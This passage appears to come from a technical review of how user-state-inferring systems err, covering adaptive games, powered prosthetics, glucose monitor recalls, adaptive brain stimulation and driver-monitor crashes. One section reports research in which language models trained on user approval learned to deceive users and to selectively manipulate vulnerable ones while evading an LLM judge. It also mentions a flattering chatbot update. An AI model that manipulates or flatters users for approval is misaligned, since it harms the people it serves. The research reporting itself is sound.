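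| Accuracy | Mean difficulty (one-level / three-level steps) | Workload (6–60) | Perceived competence (2–14) | Enjoyment (2–14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.3 / 5.9 | 32.2 | 8.8 | 10.0 |
| 70% | 5.4 / 5.6 | 34.8 | 8.9 | 10.1 |
| 90% | 6.0 / 6.1 | 37.3 | 9.3 | 10.4 |
| 100% | 6.3 / 6.6 | 36.6 | 9.6 | 10.3 |

The researchers fitted a straight line to each outcome. For every 10-point increase in accuracy, the workload score rose by 1.3 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.35 to 2.20), the effort score by 0.40 and perceived competence by 0.48. Enjoyment and feelings of pressure showed no clear change. Novak and colleagues describe the overall pattern as an improvement in user experience, which is odd because the workload also rose.

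The workload probably rose because the task got harder. Every session started at level 5, which was fairly easy after some practice, so students tended to ask for more difficulty. At 80 percent accuracy, a student whose task changes by one level at a time and who asks for a harder task in each of the first five minutes reaches level 8, because the schedule contains only one error, after the third minute. At 50 percent, errors after the first, third and fourth minutes leave her at level 4. Accuracy therefore determined how difficult the task became, and Novak and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effects of accuracy and difficulty. A further experiment could do so by giving each student the exact sequence of difficulty levels that another student had requested.

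Later sessions were always more accurate, so practice could also have raised the ratings. Students gave the three sessions average ratings of 67.3, 70.5 and 77.2 out of 100, an increase of about 10 points. In a small follow-up, 49 other students had the same accuracy throughout, and their ratings rose by only 2.4 points, so practice is unlikely to explain most of the increase. However, students whose accuracy rose from 50 to 70 percent did not give detectably lower ratings than those whose accuracy rose from 80 to 100 percent. People who have never used a good adaptive system may be unable to tell when one is performing poorly.

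The analysis doesn't support the abstract's claim that step size changed the effect of accuracy on workload. Students with three-level steps reported a workload about 4 points higher at 50 percent accuracy, but the rate at which workload rose with accuracy did not differ detectably between the groups ($p = 0.36$). The study also didn't test the theoretical limit on step size, since it didn't report how far students were from the difficulty they wanted.

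All these experiments treat the user's request as the correct action, which is reasonable for a game but less so for a training program. They measure what happens when a system disobeys its user, which isn't always the same as misreading the user's state. Their errors also had minor, reversible consequences. Novak and colleagues suspect that accuracy would matter more in air traffic control or driver monitoring, and that users there might find every accuracy below some high threshold equally unacceptable.

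Within those limits, the estimates are useful for design. A developer who expects a new sensor to add 5 points of accuracy could predict workload to rise by about 0.6 points on a scale that spans 54 points, and might reasonably leave the sensor out.

### When a real classifier makes the errors

Darzi and colleagues let working models choose the changes. Fifty students played a version of Pong for 18 minutes by tilting an arm-tracking device, and every two minutes the ball's speed and the paddles' size could change. Of the five groups of ten, one made the adjustments themselves and another got random ones. In the other three, a model made the adjustments using the score alone, the score and personality questionnaires, or the score, the questionnaires and seven physiological signals, including EEG, heart activity and breathing.

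| Basis for the adjustment | Matched the player's wish: ball speed | Matched the player's wish: paddle size |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 32.5% | 41.2% |
| Score | 53.7% | 46.2% |
| Score and personality | 43.7% | 33.5% |
| Score, personality and physiology | 62.5% | 55.0% |

The model with physiological signals was the most accurate, but its players did not report more enjoyment, competence or flow (absorption in the game). The only significant difference was that they felt more pressure than players whose game was adjusted at random. If the researchers compared every pair of groups on all five outcomes, they ran 50 tests, and chance alone would produce two or three significant results.

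Darzi and colleagues conclude that the results don't support adding physiological sensors to such games. That is fair practical advice, since the sensors are expensive and awkward to wear, but the results are weaker evidence that accuracy doesn't matter. Even players who made their own adjustments, and so got exactly what they asked for, did not report a significantly better experience than players with random adjustments. If the experiment couldn't detect a difference between full control and chance, it was unlikely to detect a gain of 9 points. With only ten people in a group, a difference would have to be very large to show up reliably.

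Among the 40 players with automatic adjustments, those whose ball speed changed more accurately also reported more enjoyment (a correlation of 0.38) and more pressure (0.43). The accuracy of paddle changes had no such link. The researchers didn't assign these accuracies, so accurate changes may not have caused the enjoyment. For example, a player who was enjoying herself might have asked for changes that were easier to predict.

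The same kind of model had been 84.1 percent accurate in an earlier study, where 30 people played at preset difficulties and the predictions had no effect on the game. In live use, its accuracy was 62.5 percent for ball speed and 55 percent for paddle size. Darzi and colleagues checked for software faults and found none. They think accuracy dropped mainly because the model faced a wider range of situations. The earlier players had met three ball speeds and three paddle sizes, while the new players could meet six speeds and four sizes.

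They then retrained the models on all 80 people from the two studies. For ball speed, the best model using every kind of data reached 62.6 percent, slightly less than the 64.6 percent reached by the best model using only the score and the current settings. For paddle size, the additional data still helped, raising the result from 55.8 to 61.7 percent. The advantage of physiological data was therefore less certain than the live results suggested.

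All the models made fewer mistakes at extreme difficulties. When the ball is already at its fastest, the player very likely wants it slower, but at moderate difficulty the right choice depends more on the individual. A system can therefore raise its measured accuracy by making bad adjustments, because they push players to extremes where the next decision is easy.

Some players breathed rapidly to find out whether their bodies influenced the game. Such behaviour can affect the error rate in a real closed loop, but not in a Wizard of Oz study.

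### Making errors less abrupt

A designer can also try to limit the effect of each error. The dance game in *Emotion- and Performance-in-the-Loop* estimates the player's emotion from her face and heart, and her performance from her movements. It combines the probabilities of seven emotions into a single score between −1 and +1, which it classes as negative, neutral or positive. If the system mistakes anger for fear, the score is still negative, so the game responds as it would have without the error. Adaptation accuracy can therefore be higher than classification accuracy.

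The policy also accounts for the system's inability to tell whether a negative emotion is frustration or boredom. Its designers reasoned that mistaking frustration for boredom would be the worse error, because a frustrated player may quit at once if the game gets harder, while a bored one loses interest slowly, which leaves time for another adjustment. The game therefore never raises the difficulty in response to a negative emotion. It lowers the difficulty when performance is poor to average and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

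The system also smooths the emotion estimate over time, so that a brief grimace has little effect. It makes at most one adjustment in each "cooldown" interval, and it moves the scoring thresholds only halfway to their new values at each update. These measures should work well against brief, isolated errors. They offer less protection to a player who scowls whenever she concentrates, because that error repeats and the cooldown would only make the game get easier more slowly.

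In the experiment, ten people played the adaptive game and ten played at a fixed difficulty. The adaptive group reported a lower workload (45.0 against 55.2) and better moods, and all of them finished the 15-minute session, while the fixed group played for an average of 13.5 minutes. No group played with the smoothing or the cooldown turned off, so the experiment can't show whether either helped. There was also no group whose game adapted to performance alone, and according to the paper, the benefit can't be attributed to emotion recognition.

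Some of the objective results may have come from an easier game, because the system can lower its scoring thresholds and slow the music. The adaptive group performed 82.5 percent of movements correctly, against 74.8 percent in the comparison group. The system itself computed this accuracy, and if it counted correct movements by the adjusted thresholds, part of the gain came from more lenient scoring. The adaptive group also had higher heart rate variability, which the paper interprets as a healthier training load, but a slower dance would raise it too by giving people less exercise.

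### The wrong walking mode

A powered leg can throw its wearer off balance, so the consequences of an error are harder to undo. *Control strategies for active lower extremity prosthetics and orthotics* (Tucker, Olivier and colleagues, 2015) divides the control of such devices into three levels. The top level infers what the wearer intends to do, such as walk on level ground or go down stairs. The middle level turns this into a target for the joint, and the bottom level drives the motor to meet it. If the top level chooses the wrong activity, the leg will make the wrong movement even if the other two levels work perfectly.

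Fleming, Stafford and colleagues (2021), in *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses*, describe how muscle signals can provide the top level of control. The signals change throughout a stride, so researchers train a separate classifier for each phase, such as when the foot is on the ground or swinging forward. The classifier only selects the walking mode, and a preprogrammed controller then determines how the knee behaves. No commercial robotic leg used muscle control when the review was published.

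In *Effects of Locomotion Mode Recognition Errors on Volitional Control*, Zhang, Liu and Huang (2015) investigated what happens when this selection is wrong. According to Medical Design Briefs' *Studying how power prosthetics fail*, participants walked in a laboratory on a customised above-knee prosthesis that the researchers had programmed to make errors. The researchers monitored participants' balance and movement and asked how stable they felt in each trial. This is a more direct test than the stair-recognition study with unpowered legs.

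Some errors did not disturb the wearer's balance. According to The Engineer's *Research aims for improvements in powered prosthetics*, errors were more noticeable when they lasted longer or occurred while the wearer's weight was on the leg. The most serious ones also involved a large change in *mechanical work*, the energy that the joint adds to or removes from the movement. For a knee, the work over a stretch of time is

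$$W = \int \tau\,\omega\,dt,$$

where $\tau$ is the torque (the turning force) and $\omega$ is the speed at which the joint turns. The relevant quantity is the difference between the work the leg does in the wrong mode and the work it would have done in the right one.

The formula helps explain why an error's duration and timing matter. In an invented example, a wrong mode adds 5 newton-metres of torque while the foot is in the air and the knee turns through 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), so the leg does 1 joule of additional work. If it instead adds 40 newton-metres while the leg is bearing weight and the knee turns through 0.3 radians, the additional work is 12 joules. A longer error gives the knee more time to turn, so the additional work can grow. An error under load also affects the leg that is holding the wearer up.

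An error count doesn't include this information. A leg that makes 20 brief errors per thousand steps, all with the foot in the air, could be safer than one that makes two under full body weight. Judged by error rate alone, the second leg would look ten times better. A validation study could report the work change and stride phase for each error, so designers could focus on the dangerous ones.

Huang, who led the research, hopes to reduce the work change to "make those errors effectively insignificant". *Intuitive and versatile bionic legs* is stricter, arguing that safe everyday use requires nearly perfect classification because people take thousands of steps a day. At 5,000 steps a day, a classifier with a 1 percent error rate would make 50 errors. The two views are compatible if most of those errors are harmless, but designers would have to show this on stairs and slopes and with tired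 wearers, as well as on a laboratory floor.

*Fusion of Bilateral Lower-Limb Neuromechanical Signals Improves Prediction of Locomotor Activities* distinguishes errors during steady walking from errors at a transition, such as the top of a staircase. Transition errors can be especially destabilising and are more likely to cause injury. Errors in steady walking are harder to anticipate and more frustrating for wearers. A company that relied on satisfaction ratings might therefore fix the frustrating errors and leave the dangerous ones.

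Muscle signals also change between sessions, which can make the errors more frequent. *An Adaptive Classification Strategy for Reliable Locomotion Mode Recognition* tested people wearing powered legs with a classifier that adjusts to these changes. The classifier performed about as well as an ordinary one in the first session and quickly recovered its accuracy in later sessions. The researchers also recorded how unstable the wearers felt, so they measured the errors' effects as well as their number.

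### Better ratings without better readings

A system can make its errors easier to accept without making fewer of them. In *Experience of Virtual Help in a Simulated BCI Stroke Rehabilitation Serious Game*, Hougaard, Knoche and colleagues (2025) tested this with 19 stroke patients. The patients blinked to reel in fish on a screen while wearing a headband that supposedly detected their blinks. An eye tracker actually detected the blinks, almost perfectly, and the program ignored some of them on a fixed schedule. This imitated a brain-computer interface, whose recognition rate is hard to control in an experiment because it can range from 11 to 92 percent between people.

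In three of the four rounds, the game also helped the patient by making successful catches count double, having another character take over the task, or preventing the bad outcome that would normally follow a missed blink. None of this help improved blink recognition. Frustration was low throughout, and no form of help changed it detectably. The ratings depended most on how much positive feedback a patient received, including feedback from the help. More positive feedback raised the sense of control by 8 percent and lowered frustration by 3 percent.

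This may be good for patients, who have to repeat tiring exercises many times and may give up if the device keeps failing. But it also makes the sense of control a poor proxy for how well the device reads its user.

Language models rewarded for approval can also learn to raise their ratings without serving their users better. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained models by reinforcement learning, which makes behavior more frequent when it earns a reward. The reward was positive feedback from simulated users. The conversations resembled ordinary uses of a chatbot, such as asking for emotional support or help with a booking. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive the simulated users when that brought better feedback.

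Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. In this case, an accurate estimate of the user's state made the harm possible.

A small calculation shows why the rarity of susceptible users offers little protection. Suppose that an honest reply pleases 70 percent of users of either kind, while a manipulative one pleases 90 percent of susceptible users and 40 percent of the rest. With 2 percent of users susceptible, the model's approval rate would be:

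| Behavior | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 70.0% |
| Manipulates everyone | 41.0% |
| Manipulates only susceptible users | 70.4% |

Selective manipulation raises the average rating by less than half a point. But it gains 20 points in every conversation with a susceptible user, and a model that can recognise those conversations can learn from them separately. A reviewer who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13 percent chance of seeing no susceptible user.

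Williams and colleagues tried mixing standard safety training into the process and using another language model as a judge to filter out harmful replies before the model could learn from them. These measures helped in some of the simulated settings and backfired in others, where the manipulation sometimes became subtler. If the judge misses some kinds of manipulation, they stay in the training data and can still earn approval. The selection effect then persists, with the judge's misses as part of the error in the score.

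Experiments with simulated users give good evidence about the training method. The experimenters know which users are susceptible, so they can check whether the model treats them differently, and no real person is harmed. But the researchers chose the 2 percent figure, so it can't be used to estimate how many real people are susceptible or in which situations. A language model also generated the simulated users' approval, so a trained model might exploit a quirk of the simulation that no person shares, or miss a tactic that would work only on people. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, which suggests that the general problem is real but can't confirm the details of the simulation.

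Experiments with simulated users also can't measure what happens after the conversation. If a chatbot tells a recovering addict what he wants to hear, the simulation can record his approval, but not whether he relapses a month later or stops trusting the people who disagree with the chatbot. Studying those effects requires real users, and researchers can't ethically train a model to manipulate vulnerable people to measure the damage. They could instead compare existing versions of a chatbot by asking users some weeks later how they are, using a measure that wasn't used in training.

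## Medical devices and driver monitors in use

The errors in those experiments had small or simulated consequences. A device that doses insulin, stimulates the brain or monitors a driver can cause serious injury when it misreads its user, and no experimenter is present to record the user's true state. Most of the evidence comes from recalls, clinical trials and crash investigations, which don't measure how often the device was wrong.

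### Glucose under the skin

A continuous glucose monitor estimates blood glucose from the glucose in the fluid between cells, which it measures with a sensor just under the skin. The wearer or an automated pump uses the readings to set the insulin dose.

Glucose takes time to pass from the blood into this fluid, so the reading lags whenever the blood level changes. In a simple model, the level in the fluid, $F$, moves towards the level in the blood, $B$, at a speed proportional to the gap between them:

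$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \frac{B-F}{\tau}.$$

Once blood glucose has been rising or falling steadily for a while, the glucose level in the fluid trails it by the rate of change multiplied by $\tau$. Suppose $\tau$ is 10 minutes and blood glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL per minute. The sensor then reads 20 mg/dL too high, so it shows 85 when the true level is 65, which is low enough to need treatment. If the wearer eats sugar and her glucose climbs at the same speed, the sensor soon reads 20 mg/dL too low. She may then eat more, because the low reading makes it seem that she hasn't recovered.

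Pressure on a glucose sensor can cause a falsely low reading. When a wearer sleeps on the sensor, her weight squeezes the tissue around it, which probably restricts the supply of fresh glucose while nearby cells keep using it up. The reading falls even though her blood glucose hasn't changed, and it recovers when she rolls over. In the record, this looks much like a real low that corrected itself.

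These errors are temporary, and a wearer who suspects one can check with a finger prick. A manufacturing fault can last as long as she wears the sensor, and feedback control turns a steady error in the sensor's readings into a steady error in her glucose level.

### Three million sensors that might read low

In November 2025, Abbott (2025) warned that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors could give falsely low readings. The company found the fault through internal testing and traced it to one of several production lines. About 3 million sensors from that line had gone to the US, and roughly half had already expired or been used.

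Abbott had by then received reports of 736 severe adverse events worldwide, 57 of them in the US, and seven deaths, all outside the US. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault as of 7 January 2026. The FDA placed the recall in its most serious class.

The FDA describes the harm as a result of wearers' own decisions. Someone whose sensor wrongly reports low glucose may eat too much carbohydrate, or skip or delay her insulin, and either will raise her glucose. The sensor supplies the wrong estimate, and the wearer chooses the action, as the policy would in an automated system.

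McCune Law Group, which represents the plaintiff in one lawsuit, alleges that a 68-year-old Californian's sensor showed 68 mg/dL when his blood glucose was actually 551. It says he ate sugar to correct the apparent low and died after cardiac arrest. The firm's account includes no court findings on these allegations. If the 551 was measured after he ate the sugar, the gap between the readings would overstate the sensor's error. His death doesn't appear to be among the seven, because Abbott counted no US deaths a week after he died, and the worldwide total had not changed by January.

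False low glucose readings can also harm people who don't eat or skip anything in response. Večernji list's *Milijuni senzora za mjerenje šećera povučeni nakon smrti pacijenata*, a Croatian newspaper article that draws on NBC News, describes a 71-year-old American who went to the emergency room several times because her monitor signalled dangerously low glucose. Finger-prick tests at the hospital showed normal levels. She has gone back to finger pricks but goes out less because she keeps thinking her glucose is falling.

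The injury count does not show how many injuries the fault caused. Abbott calls the events only "potentially associated" with the fault, and people with diabetes can have dangerously high or low glucose even with accurate sensors. To attribute an injury to the fault, an investigator would need to know that the sensor came from the affected line, what the wearer's blood glucose was at the time, and what the wearer did in response to the reading. Some of the 124 reports added between November and January may concern older injuries that people connected with the sensor only after the warning.

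The count could also be too low. A wearer whose glucose runs high for two weeks may just feel tired and never suspect the sensor. The FDA notes that these monitors are intended to replace blood tests for most treatment decisions. It advises wearers to use a blood meter when readings don't match their symptoms or expectations, but this helps only if they notice a mismatch.

Comparing sensor lots would give a much better estimate. The 57 American reports amount to about one for every 26,000 sensors that had expired or been used, but that rate is hard to interpret without the rate for sensors from the unaffected lines. Wearers presumably didn't know which line had made their sensor, so the two groups should have had similar health and habits. A difference in their injury rates before the warning would be good evidence that the fault caused harm.

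### When a pump acts on the reading

An automated insulin system uses software to make some of the wearer's dosing decisions. The American College of Physicians (2024) reported that the FDA had extended its approval of one such program, Insulet's SmartAdjust, from type 1 to type 2 diabetes. If the glucose sensor reads too low, such a system will reduce or stop the insulin.

The recall notice includes separate instructions for people whose sensor is connected to an insulin delivery device, so some of the faulty sensors may have been controlling pumps. But the total of 860 injuries doesn't separate cases where the wearer skipped a dose from cases where a pump withheld one, so it can't be used as a count of injuries from automated dosing.

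An insulin pump can respond to a false low by withholding insulin, but this raises glucose more slowly than eating sugar, as a wearer might do. However, a wearer can notice that she feels fine and check the reading, while a pump may act on a faulty reading all night as she sleeps. A brief false low could therefore do less harm when a pump responds to it than when a frightened wearer does, but a persistent one could do more.

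False highs are probably the greater danger with a pump, because it responds by adding insulin and can't take it back. In 2024, some of Abbott's Libre 3 sensors gave readings that were too high, and the FDA warned that this could lead to severe low blood sugar. The American College of Physicians mentions two reported injuries. That is far fewer than 860, but the 2024 recall may have affected less than 1 percent of American Libre 3 users, according to Abbott figures reported by MedTech Dive. The totals therefore don't show which kind of error is more dangerous to an individual wearer.

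Randomised trials have generally found that automated dosing keeps glucose in the target range for more of the day than dosing by hand. The trials compared the whole system with the decisions people would otherwise make, so the results already include any harm from ordinary sensor errors, including lags and pressure lows. But a trial with a few hundred participants provides little information about a rare manufacturing fault, which can affect a great many people at once. The recall therefore doesn't conflict with the trial results, since automated dosing can be better on average and still need protection against a bad batch of sensors.

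### Brain waves as a sign of Parkinson's symptoms

Deep brain stimulation treats the slowness and stiffness of Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses from electrodes implanted in the brain. The strength of the pulses is usually constant, although symptoms vary with medication, activity and time of day. An adaptive stimulator also records brain activity through the electrodes and adjusts the pulses in response.

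The user state is how well the patient can move, and the action is a change in stimulation strength. The usual proxy for that state is *beta power*, the strength of electrical activity at about 13 to 30 cycles per second around the electrode. *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* explains that high beta power is associated with slow or reduced movement. Activity at about 55 to 75 cycles per second, in the gamma band, is associated with dyskinesia, the involuntary movement that too much treatment can cause.

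In Medtronic's version, a clinician sets the minimum and maximum stimulation strength and one or two thresholds for the brain signal. With one threshold, the device increases stimulation when the signal is above it and reduces it when the signal is below. With two, it can hold the strength steady while the signal is between them. Even a badly misread signal can't push stimulation outside the clinician's chosen range.

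Many stimulators sit in the chest, where they can pick up the electrical pulse of each heartbeat. Some of the pulse's frequencies fall in the beta band, so the device may register a heartbeat as a worsening of symptoms and increase stimulation. The epilepsy implant described earlier is less susceptible because it sits in the skull.

Sleep is a harder problem because it changes the brain signal itself. According to the same paper, the recordings follow the patient's sleep-wake cycle, which accounts for much of their variation. Beta power generally falls in deep sleep. If a clinician set the thresholds while the patient was awake, the device may treat that fall as an improvement and reduce stimulation. This may be harmless while she is lying still, but if she gets up to walk to the bathroom, the stimulation may be too weak until the device adjusts. Cleaning up the recording wouldn't help, because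 the measurement is accurate but means something different during sleep.

Stimulation can also alter the proxy directly. Gamma activity can lock on to half the pulse frequency, so stimulation at 130 cycles per second produces a rhythm at 65. *Principles of Physiological Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation* suggests that this rhythm could be a stable and reliable control signal, which is plausible because it is easy to find. But the device would then partly measure the effect of its own stimulation, so researchers would have to show that the rhythm still tracks the patient's movement when the stimulation changes.

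### Adaptive stimulation at home

*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports the results of the main trial, ADAPT-PD, which tested Medtronic's system in people's homes. The trial enrolled 68 people in North America and Europe who were already stable on constant stimulation. Those who tolerated both the one-threshold and the two-threshold mode used each for 30 days, in random order and without knowing which was which. Participants could then continue with their chosen mode for another ten months.

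The main measure was *on-time without troublesome dyskinesia*, the hours in which symptoms were well controlled without bothersome involuntary movements. Patients recorded it in a diary. A patient met the goal if adaptive stimulation did not reduce this time by more than two hours a day compared with constant stimulation. The trial required 50 percent of patients to meet the goal, and 91 percent did with the two-threshold mode and 79 percent with the one-threshold mode.

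These results are encouraging, but the goal was modest. A patient who lost an hour and fifty minutes of good movement every day would still have met it, and the researchers chose the two-hour cutoff after the fact. The percentages also exclude people who couldn't tolerate a mode. Of the 68 people who enrolled, the trial evaluated 40 in the two-threshold mode and 35 in the one-threshold mode.

All but one of the side effects related to stimulation resolved while clinicians were setting up and adjusting the device, and no serious problems with the device occurred during the long-term follow-up. The conference abstract *Chronic Adaptive DBS Provides Similar "On" Time with Trend of Improvement* reports that 98 percent of participants chose to remain on adaptive stimulation. However, patients knew they were using the new treatment, which may have influenced both their choice and their diaries.

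It's also unclear how much the brain signal contributed. The one-threshold mode delivered 15 percent less electrical energy than constant stimulation, and perhaps constant stimulation at a slightly lower strength would have worked equally well. A stronger test would replay one patient's pattern of adjustments to another patient. If the second patient did as well as she did with adjustments based on her own beta power, tracking that signal would not explain the benefit. The diary can't be used to test this because it records hours of good movement, not whether each adjustment matched the patient's symptoms.

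Some of the doubt would go if patients did not know whether they were receiving adaptive or ordinary stimulation. HMP Global Learning Network's *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Shows Promise in Enhancing Parkinson Disease Treatment* describes a blinded, randomised pilot by Carina Oehrn and colleagues. They looked for brain signals that accompanied specific motor signs and tested whether those signals could drive the stimulation. The results suggested better control of movement and a better quality of life than with standard treatment. Choosing the signal to suit the patient seems a sensible response to the weaknesses of beta power, though a pilot is too small to show how many patients would benefit.

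### Eyes, eyelids and hands

A car with partial automation steers and controls its speed, but the driver still has to watch the road and take over when the automation fails. The car therefore needs to estimate whether she is paying attention. It can measure where she is looking, how far her eyelids are closed or whether her hands are on the wheel, and each measurement can miss a different kind of inattention.

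Most cars that check for hands on the steering wheel do so by measuring torque, the turning force on the wheel. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cites a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016. The car's automation was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the system detected torque for a total of 25 seconds. Torque is a poor proxy for attention because a driver can rest a hand on the wheel while playing a game on her phone, and an attentive driver with a light grip may apply too little force to register.

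Eyelid closure is mainly a proxy for drowsiness, because tired people blink more slowly and keep their eyes closed for longer. Glasses, poor light or a downward glance can cause errors in the camera's measurement. The monitor will also fail to detect that an alert driver is thinking about something else, because her eyes are open.

A camera that tracks gaze measures attention more directly than a sensor that measures torque on the steering wheel, and the NTSB considers Ford's combination of the two an improvement on torque alone. Ford's hands-free system, BlueCruise, uses a camera on the steering column to estimate where the driver is looking. It counts her as attentive only when she is looking toward the windshield. If she looks elsewhere for five continuous seconds, a warning appears on the instrument panel, usually with a chime. If she still doesn't look up, the warnings become more urgent,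 and eventually the car brakes.

The system does not try to detect drowsiness or impairment. Ford has a separate feature that infers drowsiness from irregular steering, but it works only when the driver is steering. It therefore does not work in hands-free mode, when a tired driver has little to keep her awake.

### An "attentive" driver in San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda on a highway in San Antonio, Texas, at 74.7 miles per hour. The Honda's driver died. Neither the Ford's driver nor the car had braked or steered to avoid the collision.

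The driver had been following directions to a charging station. The NTSB reconstructed his gaze over the last five seconds:

| Where he was looking | Duration |
|---|---|
| Navigation and entertainment screen | 1.4 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Screen | 1.6 s |
| Road | 0.4 s |
| Screen | 1.0 s |
| Road | 0.2 s |

The driver looked at the road for one second out of five. During his longest glance at the screen, the car travelled about 53 metres. Yet the monitoring system classed him as attentive throughout those five seconds, with medium to high confidence, and gave no warning.

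The camera had followed the driver's eyes, and the error came from the rule that inferred attention from gaze. Any look at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds normally reset the five-second timer. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely, spending 96 percent of the time looking away without triggering a warning.

The camera also took a photograph two seconds before impact, in which the driver's left eye looked closed and his right eye partly open. He may have been drowsy, or his eyelids may only have been lowered, since the gaze data showed him looking at the screen at that moment. A single photograph can't distinguish these possibilities, which is why eyelid monitors measure closure over time.

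Earlier warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, had not kept his attention on the road. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The system treats a warning as successful once the driver's gaze returns to the windshield. This is the improved-proxy fault again, since a warning can make a driver glance up for a fraction of a second without restoring attention to the road.

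### A phone in the line of sight

Eight days later, another Mach-E in hands-free mode hit two stationary cars on a highway in Philadelphia, killing their drivers. It was travelling at 72 miles per hour in a work zone with a limit of 45. For the last five seconds before the crash, the monitor recorded the driver as looking at the road and classed her as attentive with high confidence.

A photograph from two seconds before impact shows her facing forward with her eyes open. She is holding a partly visible dark object with straight and curved edges. The NTSB thinks she was probably using a phone near the top of the steering wheel.

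Investigators tested whether the camera would have detected the driver looking at a phone. They put another driver in the same model of car, matched his position to the photograph and asked him to look at several markers and at a phone. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel without a phone, the system correctly placed his gaze on the instruments. When he held the phone there, upright or sideways, and looked at it, the system placed his gaze on the windshield.

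The camera on the steering column can estimate the direction of a driver's gaze, but a phone and the road behind it may lie in the same direction. The camera can't see an object held between the top of the wheel and the windshield, so the system would need another measurement, such as a view of the driver's hands, to tell whether the driver is looking at a phone or the road.

The test involved one driver and one car, so it proves that the misreading can happen but doesn't show how often. It also doesn't prove that the Philadelphia driver was looking at her phone. The NTSB also found that she was impaired by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis. If she was looking past the phone at the road, the gaze estimate was right and her impairment may have kept her from responding. Whether she was looking at the phone or the road, "attentive" was probably the wrong label.

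Even a sober driver who sees a hazard may not react to it. The NTSB cites a 2018 study by Victor and colleagues, in which drivers noticed a hazard but expected the automation to deal with it. Their eyes were on the road and their hands were on the wheel, so neither proxy for attention would have revealed the problem.

### Would a stricter monitor have helped?

Stricter rules already exist. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, sets requirements for monitors in cars that seek its top ratings. The NTSB compared them with the system in the two 2022 Fords:

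| | Ford's monitor | Euro NCAP's requirement |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Warning after 5 s | Warning after 3 s |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Counted, with a limit of 10 s in any 30 s |
| Look at the road that resets the count | Usually 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Phone held at the steering wheel | Not detected | Detected in specified positions |

The San Antonio driver looked away for at least 14 of his last 30 seconds, so he would have exceeded the ten-second limit before the crash. Another warning might not have prevented the collision, since he had already received two and gone back to the screen. A monitor that kept sounding until he had watched the road for two seconds might have worked better. In Philadelphia, phone detection could have triggered a warning, but the driver would still have been impaired. The highest phone position in Euro NCAP's test, as the NTSB describes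 it, is just below the view through the windshield, so a monitor could perhaps pass the test and still miss a phone held up in the driver's view of the road.

The NTSB treats the monitor's weaknesses as safety findings but does not include them in its statements of probable cause. It attributes the San Antonio crash to the driver's distraction and overreliance on the automation, and the Philadelphia crash to impairment, distraction and overreliance. Contributing factors included the San Antonio car's failure to detect the stationary vehicle and the Philadelphia car's speed. This seems fair, because the records show that the monitor failed to flag two drivers it should have flagged, but not that a correct classification would have saved anyone.

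A missed distraction is especially dangerous at these speeds because the car's other safeguards are weak. Ford designed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 miles per hour, because the sensors may mistake signs or bridges for vehicles and cause needless braking. Ford also said it wouldn't expect its emergency braking to respond to a stationary car under most of the conditions in these crashes. The cruise control design reduces false braking but makes safety depend more on the driver's attention, and therefore on the system that monitors it.

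Stricter monitoring may also warn drivers who look away from the windshield for a good reason, such as checking a blind spot or watching a merging truck. Looking away like this for five continuous seconds would be rare, but ten seconds in total over half a minute may not be, especially in heavy traffic. If warnings often interrupt careful drivers, some will learn to ignore them or find a way around them.

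Crash records can't show how common either error is. Ford's monitoring module saves detailed gaze data only around a crash, hard braking by the driver or automatic emergency braking, so it keeps no such data for the many trips on which a driver was distracted but none of these happened. The list of crashes is probably incomplete too. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

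Data from ordinary driving are more representative but still lack labels for the driver's actual state. In a 2025 study by Mueller and colleagues, cited by the NTSB, drivers whose cars required hands on the wheel received a first hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 65 miles per hour. Some drivers had let go of the wheel and others may have been holding it too lightly, and a count of warnings can't separate them. Researchers would need to review video of the drivers, including periods without warnings, to estimate how many warnings were false and how many distractions the system missed.

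The NTSB has asked Ford to make its driver monitor count repeated short glances and distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone. According to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*, Ford told Reuters that it would seriously consider the recommendations and pointed out that one of the drivers was impaired by alcohol. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new vehicles from July 2026. The US has no equivalent standard.

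A car can also depend less on the estimate. The NTSB cites research on systems that share the steering with the driver and let the car drift a little within its lane. Drivers can feel that the automation is imperfect, and they stay more engaged. The NTSB considers this design a stronger approach than warnings because it encourages attention without having to detect inattention. It works only while the driver's hands are on the wheel, so it can't help a hands-free system like the one in these two crashes.

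## Chatbots that classify their users

A chatbot's developer may try to infer how old a user is, whether she is in danger and whether the last answer helped her. The only evidence is usually what she types and how she uses her account, whereas a driver monitor has a camera pointed at the driver. Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI's ChatGPT, which by the company's count had more than a billion weekly users in September 2026.

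### Guessing a user's age

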